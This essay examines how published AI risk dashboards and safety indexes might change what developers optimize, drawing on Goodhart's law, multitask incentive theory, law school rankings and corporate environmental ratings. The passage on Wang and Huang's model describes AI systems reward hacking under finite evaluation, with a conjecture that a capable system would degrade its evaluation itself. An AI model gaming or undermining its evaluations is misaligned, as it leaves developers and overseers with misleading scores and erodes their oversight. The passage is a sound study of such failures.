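# How public AI risk dashboards could change what developers optimize

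## What AI risk dashboards are and why publishing a score can change behaviour

An AI risk dashboard is a regularly updated public page or report that summarizes several measurements of AI models or of the companies that build them. Some dashboards plot how fast models are gaining a skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Others give companies letter grades for their safety practices. Governments, nonprofits, university groups and AI developers have published them, mostly since 2023, and many of the readers are not specialists. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) write in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that journalists, policy analysts and members of the public may now come across claims about model safety in company reports, papers and leaderboards.

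If labs, journalists and officials all watch a score, developers might do more of the safety work it stands for. They might also pull people off work that nobody scores, or find a way to raise the score while leaving the model much as it was. Social scientists use the word *reactivity* for any change in people's or organizations' behaviour that measurement itself causes, good or bad. For example, a company might write its first whistleblowing policy because an index gives credit for having one. *Gaming* is a narrower term for raising a score without proportionately improving what it stands for, such as by training a model on the test questions.

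### Four kinds of tracker

Capability trackers measure what models can do and how quickly that changes. One example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023 and draws trend lines from the results. For cyber tasks, the institute estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without help. It estimates that this length was doubling roughly every eight months.

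Other trackers test how models behave. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, launched one called the Risk Index in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. CAIS puts each model through six tests for high-risk behaviours and averages the results. Each test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks or questions used to score models. The average is a *composite indicator*, a single number that combines several measurements. The method of combining them can change the score. Emmerson and colleagues built a similar dashboard from 19 benchmarks, and scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each item.

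Grades of company practice come more from reading documents than from running models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and also used a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

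Finally, labs publish some figures about themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a measure for comparing developers and for shared safety standards. The release covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase. Outsiders can interpret such figures but cannot easily rerun the tests behind them.

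Publishers want different things from their readers. The AI Security Institute writes that it aims to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The Future of Life Institute wants companies to change, and its *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists promoting robust safety practices among its aims. Benchmark builders often just want a good measurement. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores companies on what they disclose, describes a similar theory of change for composite indexes and ordinary benchmarks, which is roughly that people work on what others can see and compare. If that is right, a score's effect depends less on the publisher's intentions than on whether anyone gains or loses by it.

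### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known warning about this came from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks targeted measures of the money supply because these had tracked the rest of the economy fairly well. The relationships then broke down. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock of 1973–74, but it looked worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

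At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line. It is now known as Goodhart's law, and usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by raising or lowering it.

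The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law, usually cited in its 1976 version. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. In another, police forces under pressure to solve more crimes left complaints unrecorded, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that Campbell arguably formulated the idea before Goodhart.

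In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people now repeat, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is catchier than Goodhart's or Campbell's original, and also stronger, because neither of them implies that a measure under pressure becomes worthless. Goodhart was describing a statistical relationship that weakens under pressure. Campbell added that the work being measured can also get worse. A police force, for example, can make its crime figures unreliable without policing any worse, or it can damage both.

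Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that usually share the one name.

- *Regressional*: a measure equals the true goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the top scorer picks partly for luck. This happens with any inexact measure, even if nobody does anything wrong.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among middling models, refusing more harmful requests may go with being safer. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on such a test and be useless.
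- *Causal*: someone intervenes on a thing that moves the measure but not the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: the people under measurement have aims of their own and act with the measure in view.

Only the adversarial mechanism necessarily involves gaming in the ordinary sense. The other three can mislead a dashboard's readers even when no one cheats, so catching cheats would not prevent them.

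### Measured work and unmeasured work

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a published number, while a second body of theory deals with what the number leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Some teachers also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught doing in 1989 by handing out answers to a state test. The opponents' concern applies even if every teacher is honest, because teachers have limited attention and pay affects where they direct it.

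In the model the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a cost. Take two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, and suppose that the measurement is perfectly accurate. The best rate of reward for the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ captures how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets more costly. C₁₂ captures how far effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. If the tasks compete for the same attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should cut the reward, in some cases to nothing. If they help each other along, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should go up.

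Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without care is worth nothing. Among contracts that pay in proportion to measured performance, the best is a flat fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Much of the disagreement about AI dashboards is about whether the equivalent assumption holds for labs. The more unglamorous safety work someone thinks labs already do, the more reason they have to worry that scores will crowd it out.

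A good dashboard score can work like a reward, because customers, recruits and regulators may all treat a company better for it. In a hypothetical example, a lab has 100 hours for safety work and spends *a* hours on work that a dashboard measures and *b* hours on work that no one measures. True safety is √a + √b, so both kinds of work have diminishing returns. The lab's reward is r·√a + √b, where *r* stands for how much the outside world cares about the measured part. That reward is highest when an extra hour of either kind of work would add the same amount to it, which happens when a = r²·b.

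| | Hours on measured work | Hours on unmeasured work | Measured safety (√a) | True safety (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dashboard (r = 1), 100 hours | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Dashboard (r = 2), 100 hours | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Dashboard (r = 2), 130 hours | 104 | 26 | 10.2 | 15.3 |

With r = 1, the lab splits its time evenly and true safety is 14.1. A dashboard that doubles *r* shifts the split to 80 and 20. Safety as measured by the dashboard rises from 7.1 to 8.9, while true safety falls to 13.4. If public attention also persuades the lab to spend more on safety, and the budget grows to 130 hours, true safety rises to 15.3, above its original level, even though the split is still 80 to 20. The break-even budget is about 111 hours. Whether the dashboard improves true safety therefore depends on whether it adds effort or only moves it. Measured safety rises in both cases, so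 readers can't tell from the dashboard which has happened.

The example favours the sceptics in one respect, because the lab starts from a perfect balance. Suppose the lab had instead been neglecting the measured work, with *r* at one half and a split of 20 and 80. True safety would start at 13.4. A dashboard that raised *r* to 1 would lift it to 14.1 with no extra hours, because effort would shift to the neglected work.

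The example is also too favourable to dashboards because it assumes that every measured hour does some good. If a quarter of those hours go into coaching the model on test items, which raises only the score, true safety drops to 12.2 with the budget still at 100 hours. Even with 130 hours, it reaches only 13.9, slightly below its starting value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, where the work allows it, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab could similarly protect a budget for safety research that no index covers, though it might not do so under pressure.

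### Developers' priorities, press coverage and policy

A published score can have its effect through three channels: developers' own priorities, press coverage and policy.

A published score can change behaviour most directly through "hill-climbing", in which engineers make a change, check whether the benchmark score went up, and keep the change if it did. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that makers of safety benchmarks described this use, and that some complained a benchmark loses its value for hill-climbing once all the models score near the top. They also named Goodhart's law and the leaking of test questions as threats. Only one participant reported updating his benchmark regularly in response. The others cited the time and money it would take, or the lack of any incentive.

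A score can influence people who don't trust it. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) knew that fixed benchmarks encourage gaming and that people can manipulate voting-based leaderboards. They still used leaderboards as "weak priors" for narrowing down a long list of models, partly because everyone else refers to them. A lab may likewise care a great deal about its place in a ranking it privately thinks is silly.

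Press coverage favours results that fit in a headline, such as letter grades. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a *Fortune* article on an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, Kulp (2025) treated the grades as a school report that no company would want to display. Readers are more likely to miss the caveats. Axios explained how the 2026 grades were produced and reported that four of the nine companies had not answered the survey, but not every reader gets that far. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score meant, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent. Because this was a small convenience sample and participants rated their own understanding, the number who actually understood what the score did not represent may be lower than ten.

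Policymakers already want numbers on AI risk. The UK government promoted the trends report as "putting hard numbers behind" a debate short on evidence in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and as a way to cut through hype and misinformation in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Emmerson and colleagues observe, however, that the law does not specify which technical tests would give meaningful evidence. A well-known public score could easily fill that gap, whether or not its makers designed it for that purpose.

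Press and policy matter here largely because they affect the two quantities in the worked example, the budget and *r*. An embarrassing headline might get a company to hire more safety staff, which raises the budget. A rule that names one test raises *r* for that test but may add nothing to the budget.

### What older rankings can teach, and where the comparison is weak

Nobody has observed AI dashboards for long enough to know how they change developers' behaviour. Three older scores have much longer records and are closely relevant: the *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools, the environmental ratings that the firm KLD gave to companies, and the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking of countries. In each case, an outside body reduced a complicated institution to a score or rank for an audience that could not easily check it. The institutions had limited budgets, reputations to protect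 and some influence over the data, much as AI developers do. Researchers also had time to compare behaviour before and after the scores were published, and to look for both real improvement and gaming. Some of the vocabulary and ideas used to discuss scores come from these cases, including *commensuration*, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale, and the idea that a ranking can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

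The comparison is weaker in three places. First, there are very few leading AI developers. Researchers could compare many law schools, companies or countries, but in an index of nine companies, one firm's policy change can look like a trend, and few others are left to compare it with. A handful of firms can also negotiate with a scorer, or decline to take part, in a way that a middling law school cannot.

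AI also changes faster than law schools do. A law school is much the same a year later, so an annual ranking still describes it. The AI Security Institute now reports that its measure of cyber task length has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends. A test that separates strong models from weak ones in spring may give all of them full marks by winter. But a short-lived test also gives developers less time to learn its quirks.

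The third and most serious weakness is that developers can train a model directly on the test. The Texarkana contractors had to coach children one at a time, but if a developer puts a public benchmark into the training data, even by accident, every copy of the model will carry the answers. Emmerson and colleagues therefore leave results on the original published questions out of their final scores and count only reworded versions and simulated work settings.

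Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. The worker is the AI system, and the reward comes from the evaluation its developer uses in training. The system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If *w* is how much the developer truly values a quality, the system acts as though an uncovered quality were worth only (1 − λ)·w, where λ is the degree to which its behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the developer's real aims. It acts as though a covered quality were worth that amount plus λ times the quality's weight in the evaluation. They prove that uncovered qualities never get more effort than they should, and generally get less.

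The proof compares the trained system with an ideal one that has the same budget, so it does not show that scoring a system leaves it worse than not scoring it. The paper's title makes the result sound bleaker than it is. In the worked example, scoring falls short of the ideal but still improves on no scoring when the extra hours outweigh a bad split. AI also has one advantage over human workers here, because a developer can often inspect the reward model, the program that scores outputs during training, and calculate in advance which qualities it will over-reward, while a head teacher cannot do that with an exam.

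Wang and Huang are less reassuring about systems that use many tools. Every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of interactions checked shrinks towards zero. They also conjecture, with only part of the formal argument worked out, that a capable enough system would stop gaming the evaluation from inside and start degrading the evaluation itself. They call this the Campbell regime, to distinguish it from the milder Goodhart regime.

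## U.S. News law school rankings

*U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, first ranked law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. It is far more influential than any rival ranking. It covers every accredited law school, whereas rankings of other graduate programmes usually stop at the top 25 or 50. Sociologists have studied its effects on the schools for more than twenty years.

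### How the score works

U.S. News scores each law school using a weighted average of about a dozen measures. The table shows each measure's weight, as a percentage of the total score, in 2003 and just before and after a large revision in 2023. The 2003 weights come from Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), and the others come from TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023).

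| Measure | 2003 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Median score on the entrance exam (LSAT) | 12.5 | 11.25 | 5 |
| Median undergraduate grades | 10 | 8.75 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Employment at graduation | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Employment nine or ten months later | 12 | 14 | 33 |
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 3 | 25 |
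| Student debt | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Spending per student | 11.25 | 10 | 0 |
| Student-faculty ratio | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Library | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

Until 2023, reputation counted for more than any other factor in the rankings. U.S. News measured reputation among academics by asking deans and some professors to rate other schools from 1 ("marginal") to 5 ("outstanding"), according to its *USNWR Law Methodology* (2008). U.S. News chose to weight reputation at 40% and the library at 0.75%, and nothing about legal education required those numbers.

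Stated weights can also be a poor guide to what moves a ranking. In a 1998 study for the Association of American Law Schools, Klein and Hamilton found that the median LSAT score alone could explain 90% of the differences in rank. Schools with high test scores also tend to have good reputations and plenty of money, so the other measures may have affected rank too. Still, a dean who wanted a higher rank could see that raising the median LSAT score was the place to start.

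Converting scores to ranks then magnified small differences. Sauder and Lancaster estimated all the schools' scores for 2000–2003 and found that they roughly followed a bell curve, with most schools near the middle. In a bell curve of 180 schools, a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) moves a school past about one rival near the top, six around 50th place and seven in the middle. At the time, U.S. News gave individual ranks only to the top 50 and sorted the rest into three tiers. The line between the second and third tiers fell almost exactly in the middle of the curve, where neighbouring schools were hardest to tell apart. About 68% of the individually ranked schools changed rank in a typical year, and Sauder and Lancaster attributed most of that movement to chance.

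### What law school staff described

The best-known study of the ranking's effects is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They studied, mainly through interviews, how a ranking that most law schools considered inaccurate could still change what those schools did. Sauder and Lancaster, who quote from the same project, report 135 in-depth interviews with deans, admissions and careers staff, and professors at more than 50 schools.

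One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder identify is commensuration, which here means putting unlike schools on one scale. A school that trains working-class students for local practice differs in kind from one that supplies Wall Street firms, but a ranking shows only a gap of, say, 60 places, which makes the first look like a poor version of the second. Applicants like commensuration because it makes schools easy to compare. It also lets a university trustee who knows nothing about legal education notice when a school's rank falls.

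The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Suppose chance moves a school from the second tier to the third. If good applicants and employers then go elsewhere, the school really does get worse. One administrator whose school had fallen to the third tier described "a vicious cycle" in which students asked why they should come to a third-tier school and employers asked why they should hire from one.

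Espeland and Sauder also suggest that professors filling in the reputation survey may rely on the previous year's rank when they know little about a school. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In a 2001 study, Richard Schmalbeck found that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next year's survey.

Espeland and Sauder describe three kinds of effect: redistributed resources, redefined work and gaming. Schools moved scholarship money away from students who needed it and towards students whose LSAT scores would raise the median. They also spent much more on marketing, including expensive brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. Careers offices, which had mostly advised students, focused on getting the employment figure as high as possible. Much of this only moved effort from one task to another, as the multitask model would predict.

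Some schools gamed the rankings by steering applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes or admitting them later as transfer students, because the formula counted only the scores of full-time first-years. Others encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply, so they could reject more applicants and look more selective. Some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment figures.

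U.S. News responded to some of these tactics. In 2009 it began counting part-time students' scores, which ended the advantage of the part-time route but left the transfer route open. In the mid-2010s it gave less credit for jobs that schools paid for themselves, even if the job required a law licence. The College of William & Mary, which had hired some of its own graduates, was among the schools hurt by this change, according to ABA Journal's *Yale remains No. 1 in US News law school rankings*.

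That rule had a drawback, because a school-funded fellowship can also be a real job at a charity that could not otherwise afford a lawyer. U.S. News now gives full credit to full-time, long-term fellowships if the role requires a law degree or bar passage (TaxProf Blog, 2026). The employment figure would be the same whether a school paid for such a post out of public spirit or to lift its rank.

### Why schools could not keep the ranking at a distance

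Organizations often respond to an unwelcome outside demand by complying on paper and carrying on as before. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to explain why law schools failed to do this. Foucault argued that modern institutions such as prisons and schools control people largely by watching them and comparing them with a norm, until they start to watch and correct themselves. Sauder and Espeland argue that law school staff likewise came to judge themselves and their schools by the ranking, including many who thought it was nonsense.

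Law schools paid attention to the rankings partly out of anxiety, since a school could fall without having done anything differently. The rankings also appealed to administrators who thought they could work out how to beat them. Even opponents paid attention, because they had to study the formula to attack it.

Ordinary incentives could explain the same behaviour without Foucault. One dean in the interviews said that if a worse rank means worse students, it would be "stupid in a competitive environment" not to do what helps the rank. This dean had made a calculation and had not necessarily changed their idea of a good school. Schools that respond only to incentives should lose interest in the ranking once applicants, employers and donors do, whereas staff who have absorbed its idea of a good school will keep watching it.

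### How much applicants respond

Sauder and Lancaster tested the rankings' effect on admissions with data for 1996–2003. Their main analysis in effect compares each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any school characteristics that stay constant. It also adjusts for national changes in the number of applicants.

Among the top 50 schools, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications, or about 1% more for a school like the University of Wisconsin, which received 1,915. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of at least 160 by 0.13 percentage points and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points, and it lowered the acceptance rate by 0.2 points. Schools in the top tier received 177 more applications than they would have in the fourth tier, but the lower three tiers did not differ reliably from one another. A better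 rank did not lead schools to charge more.

Large drops in rank hurt schools more. Wisconsin dropped from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications fell by nearly 20% the next year, compared with an average decline of 9% for top-tier schools. The number of its applicants scoring at least 160 on the LSAT fell from 614 to 444.

Sauder and Lancaster then asked whether a school's rank affects its later rank. They found that an extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's next rank by about half a place, even after accounting for its previous rank. They call this a spiral, but their estimates suggest that the effect shrinks quickly with each round. A school that fell ten places would lose about 1.3 percentage points of high-scoring applicants, and that loss would lower its rank by a further 0.6 of a place. Employers and donors, whom the study does not cover, could make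 the spiral worse. But the half-place estimate may be too high, because this part of the analysis does not fully remove lasting differences between schools.

Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, found less of an effect in data from 2014 to 2023. They compared each school's change in rank with the next year's change in its entering class's standing on LSAT scores and grades. The correlations were all weak, mostly between −0.12 and 0.09, and several were negative. They conclude that applicants have stopped caring about the ranking and that schools can safely ignore it.

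This claim goes further than the evidence. Effects as small as the ones Sauder and Lancaster measured would hardly show up in this kind of correlation. A school that falls in the rankings can also spend more on scholarships to protect its median LSAT score, so its entering class would look unchanged even though the fall had cost it money. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) reports that another study, covering all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, found that applicants do care about rank, especially at the very top. Most applicants probably respond a little to rank, with the strongest response for a few famous schools.

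Frye and Ryan also observe that schools still celebrate every rise and mourn every fall. If applicants really are indifferent, this somewhat supports the 2009 argument that staff have absorbed the ranking. But schools have other audiences too. Another dean interviewed for Espeland and Sauder's project said that faculties call the rankings "a bunch of hooey" until the school drops and the trustees ask why they should give it more money.

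Interviews are better evidence on motives and gaming than panel data (records of the same schools over several years), because no admissions dataset records why a dean moved scholarship money or told a weak applicant to try again as a transfer student. But interviews can't show how common a tactic was or how much it mattered, and people who dislike a ranking may blame it for changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers can use panel data to estimate the size of an effect, but only on things that someone counted. If a scandal lowers both a school's rank and its applications in the same year, they may mistake the scandal's effect on applications for the ranking's. Neither method provides a comparison group of similar law schools that U.S. News didn't rank.

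### The case for the rankings

In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter telling applicants that the ranking left out much of what mattered to them, such as the quality and accessibility of teachers. Deans have an interest in not being ranked, and U.S. News made that point in 1990, when it wrote that it was easier to compare compact-disc players than professional schools and that some educators preferred to keep it that way.

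Mitchell Berger defended the ranking in 2001, arguing that it gives applicants convenient and plausibly accurate information and makes schools answer for the education they provide. One of the few deans who agreed said that a dean could once "pontificate about how great his program was", and that numbers had made it harder to fool people. On this view, the pressure on schools is desirable because complacent ones now have to explain themselves.

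Russell Korobkin defended the ranking in 1998 by arguing that its real value is in matching the best students with the best employers. That works as long as everyone uses the same list, and doesn't depend much on the list's accuracy. On this view, the self-fulfilling prophecy is part of how the ranking matches them. The legal journalist David Lat, for example, recalls in Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) that some 30 years ago he simply picked the highest-ranked school that admitted him, which was Yale.

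Berger's argument is more relevant to anyone who wants scores to improve conduct, and it depends on what the formula rewards. Pressure to raise bar passage rates could help students if schools respond by teaching weaker students better. It is harder to see how pressure to spend more per student, regardless of what the money buys, would help them.

### The boycott and the new formula

In late 2022, Yale, Harvard and several other elite schools stopped giving data to U.S. News. Yale complained that the formula undervalued programmes that support public-interest careers, need-based aid and working-class students, according to Tipping the Scales' *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants’ Choices, Study Finds*. By February 2023, 42 law schools had joined the boycott, by TaxProf Blog's count.

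After consulting more than 100 deans and school representatives, U.S. News announced in January 2023 that it would rank every law school, including those that had withdrawn from its survey. It would use data that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already required them to publish. An index can also rate AI companies that ignore its survey from public information, but it has much less to use because no accreditor requires those companies to publish standard figures.

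The boycotters got many of the changes they wanted. U.S. News halved the weight on reputation among academics and more than halved the weights on LSAT scores and grades. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking* describes the cuts to LSAT scores and grades as a concession to critics such as Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, who had argued that the old weights pushed schools to give aid to high scorers over poorer applicants. U.S. News also dropped spending per student, which schools did not report to the Bar Association and could easily manipulate, as the Duke law professor Stuart Benjamin notes in *The US News T14 Is Dead*. The weight on jobs and bar passage rose from 21% of the score to 58%.

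The new methodology could change a school's rank a great deal even if the school stayed the same. Before the new ranking came out, the consultant Mike Spivey modelled its likely weights. His median projections moved the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota up 33 places and Florida International up 32, according to TaxProf Blog's *The Law Schools Most Impacted By The Methodology Changes* (2023). ABA Journal's *Following methodology changes for US News rankings* reported that the top ten barely moved when the ranking appeared, but 14 schools below them rose significantly.

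It is much less clear whether schools then behaved differently. Scholarship budgets would be the best evidence, because if Gerken was right, need-based aid should have started to recover after 2023. Most of the commentary since then has been about ranks.

Schools may also change less than the new weights suggest. Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, argues that bar results depend far more on the students a school admits than on the legal education it provides. If so, a school that wants a better bar-passage rate still has a reason to admit students with high LSAT scores, even though the LSAT now counts for only 5%. The larger weight on employment also makes each school-funded fellowship count for more in a school's rank.

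The ranking has become less stable. From 1990 to 2022 the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places almost without exception, and Benjamin finds that this group has since broken up. He attributes the greater movement to the weight given to figures that change from year to year, such as employment. Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News wanted more movement to keep schools' attention, though they offer no direct evidence. U.S. News now averages the employment results of two graduating classes, which should reduce some of the noise.

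In the April 2026 ranking, a school's overall rank could differ widely from its reputation among academics. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) shows that Berkeley tied for fifth in reputation but ranked 16th overall, while Georgetown tied for 11th in reputation but ranked 18th overall. Yale lost first place for the first time, to Stanford, and fell to a tie for second with Chicago. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026) attributes the change to jobs and bar passage. It gives Stanford's placement rate for 2024 as 98.4%, and in a class of 180, one percentage point is about two graduates.

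## KLD's environmental ratings of companies

Environmental ratings of companies allow a stricter test than law school rankings, because researchers can check whether rated companies pollute less. US law makes many plants report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release, whether or not anyone rates their owners. Researchers could see how American law schools responded to *U.S. News*, but not whether legal education improved, because no independent yearly figure measures how well each school teaches.

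The best-studied ratings came from KLD Research & Analytics, an American firm that Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini set up in 1990. It rated companies mainly for investors who wanted to hold shares only in responsible ones. A company with a bad rating could lose some of those investors. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, the pension fund TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the stock, as Chatterji and Toffel (2007) recount in *Shamed and Able*.

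### What KLD rated and what plants reported

KLD's analysts gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths" and seven "concerns". Strengths included recycling, clean energy and pollution prevention. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and recent fines for breaking environmental law. The analysts drew on company reports, government records, news coverage and conversations with managers, and used their own judgement on matters such as how serious a lawsuit was. One company's rating could improve without another's getting worse, whereas a law school can rise in the rankings only by overtaking another school.

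The emissions figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. A plant in a listed industry must report if it has more than ten employees and handles more than a set amount of any of about 650 chemicals. Plants supply their own figures, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects sites and can fine those that break the reporting rules. KLD also used government emissions data, so the outcome is not fully independent of the rating. A company that wanted to remove its "substantial emissions" concern had a reason to lower its reported emissions, ideally by polluting less.

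### What happened when KLD rated more companies

KLD at first rated the members of two stock indexes, the S&P 500 and its own Domini 400. In 2001 it extended its coverage to the 1,000 largest US public companies, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. KLD chose these companies by size, and they had no say. This made the expansion a natural experiment, an unplanned event that sorts subjects roughly as a researcher running a trial would. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this experiment in *How firms respond to being rated*. Their earlier working paper covers 653 small and medium-sized listed firms from 1999 to 2004.

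Chatterji and Toffel compared three groups of firms. Those with a poor first rating had at least one concern and no strengths. Those with a "mixed or good" rating had any other combination, including no strengths and no concerns. The third group was never rated. For each rated group, they estimated the change in emissions after the rating and subtracted the change among never-rated firms, which removes the effect of any new technology or regulation that affected all firms equally. They also adjusted for company size and the number of plants that reported.

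Poorly rated firms cut their emissions by 0.64 log points more than never-rated firms did, which would leave their emissions about 47% lower than they would otherwise have been. They also incurred regulatory penalties at 57% of the rate that the never-rated firms' record would predict. Firms with mixed or good ratings improved less on both measures. Because emissions and penalties both feed into KLD's concerns, the results can't show whether firms diverted the extra effort from something KLD didn't rate.

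Chatterji and Toffel worked in logarithms, which give a percentage cut at a small firm as much influence as the same cut at a large one. The 47% therefore does not mean that total pollution from these firms nearly halved. They also had to add one pound to every total to keep firms reporting zero in the analysis, so a firm that goes from 1,000 pounds to zero moves the average three times as much as one that goes from ten million pounds to one million. The smaller firm might reach zero just by falling slightly below the reporting threshold. The totals also ignore toxicity, so a firm that replaced a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a more toxic one would seem to have improved.

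The response was concentrated among firms that could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel split the sample by whether a firm's emissions per dollar of revenue, before any ratings, were above its industry's median. Among firms above the median, poorly rated ones cut emissions by 0.74 log points (about 52%) more than never-rated ones. There was no detectable difference among the other firms.

A plant that pollutes heavily can often reduce its emissions with simple changes. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) collects examples from EPA reports. One electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by changing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. An electrical equipment maker reduced its margin of error in cutting copper wire from 10% to 7%, and a chemicals firm had supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks. A firm that has already made such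 changes may need expensive new technology to reduce its emissions further.

### Other explanations for the fall in emissions

The obvious alternative explanation is regression to the mean. A firm might get a poor rating after an unusually bad year and then return to normal even if the rating had no effect. The natural experiment does not rule this out, because although KLD used size to choose which firms to rate, a poor rating still depended on the firm's conduct.

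The timing of the ratings is evidence against regression to the mean, at least for firms that KLD first rated in 2001. The EPA published emissions data about two years late, so those ratings mostly reflected emissions from 1999 or earlier. If 1999 had been an unusually bad year for the poorly rated firms, their emissions should have fallen in 2000, before KLD rated them. Chatterji and Toffel found no reliable difference between the groups' trends from 1999 to 2000. They also compared dirty firms with other dirty firms, whose emissions should have fallen too. But one year-to-year change is weak evidence, and it doesn't rule out regression to the mean for a firm that had a bad 2001 and was first rated in 2003.

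Something else may have affected the dirtiest industries at the same time, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Poor ratings were more common in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals and metals. If a slump, a new rule or an activist campaign reduced emissions there after 2001, poorly rated firms would seem to have responded to KLD. Adjusting for nationwide trends does not rule this out. Chatterji and Toffel acknowledge that they cannot be sure firms responded to the ratings rather than to related pressures. Their data end in 2004, too soon to tell whether the improvement lasted.

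Firms might also have polluted as much as before and reported less. The drop in penalties makes this less likely to be the main explanation, because regulators rather than companies decide on penalties. Sharkey and Bromley add that the share of rated firms with good ratings fell along with emissions between 2001 and 2004, whereas successful gaming should have raised ratings. However, KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, which changed the mix of rated firms and weakens this evidence.

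### When a firm's competitors have ratings too

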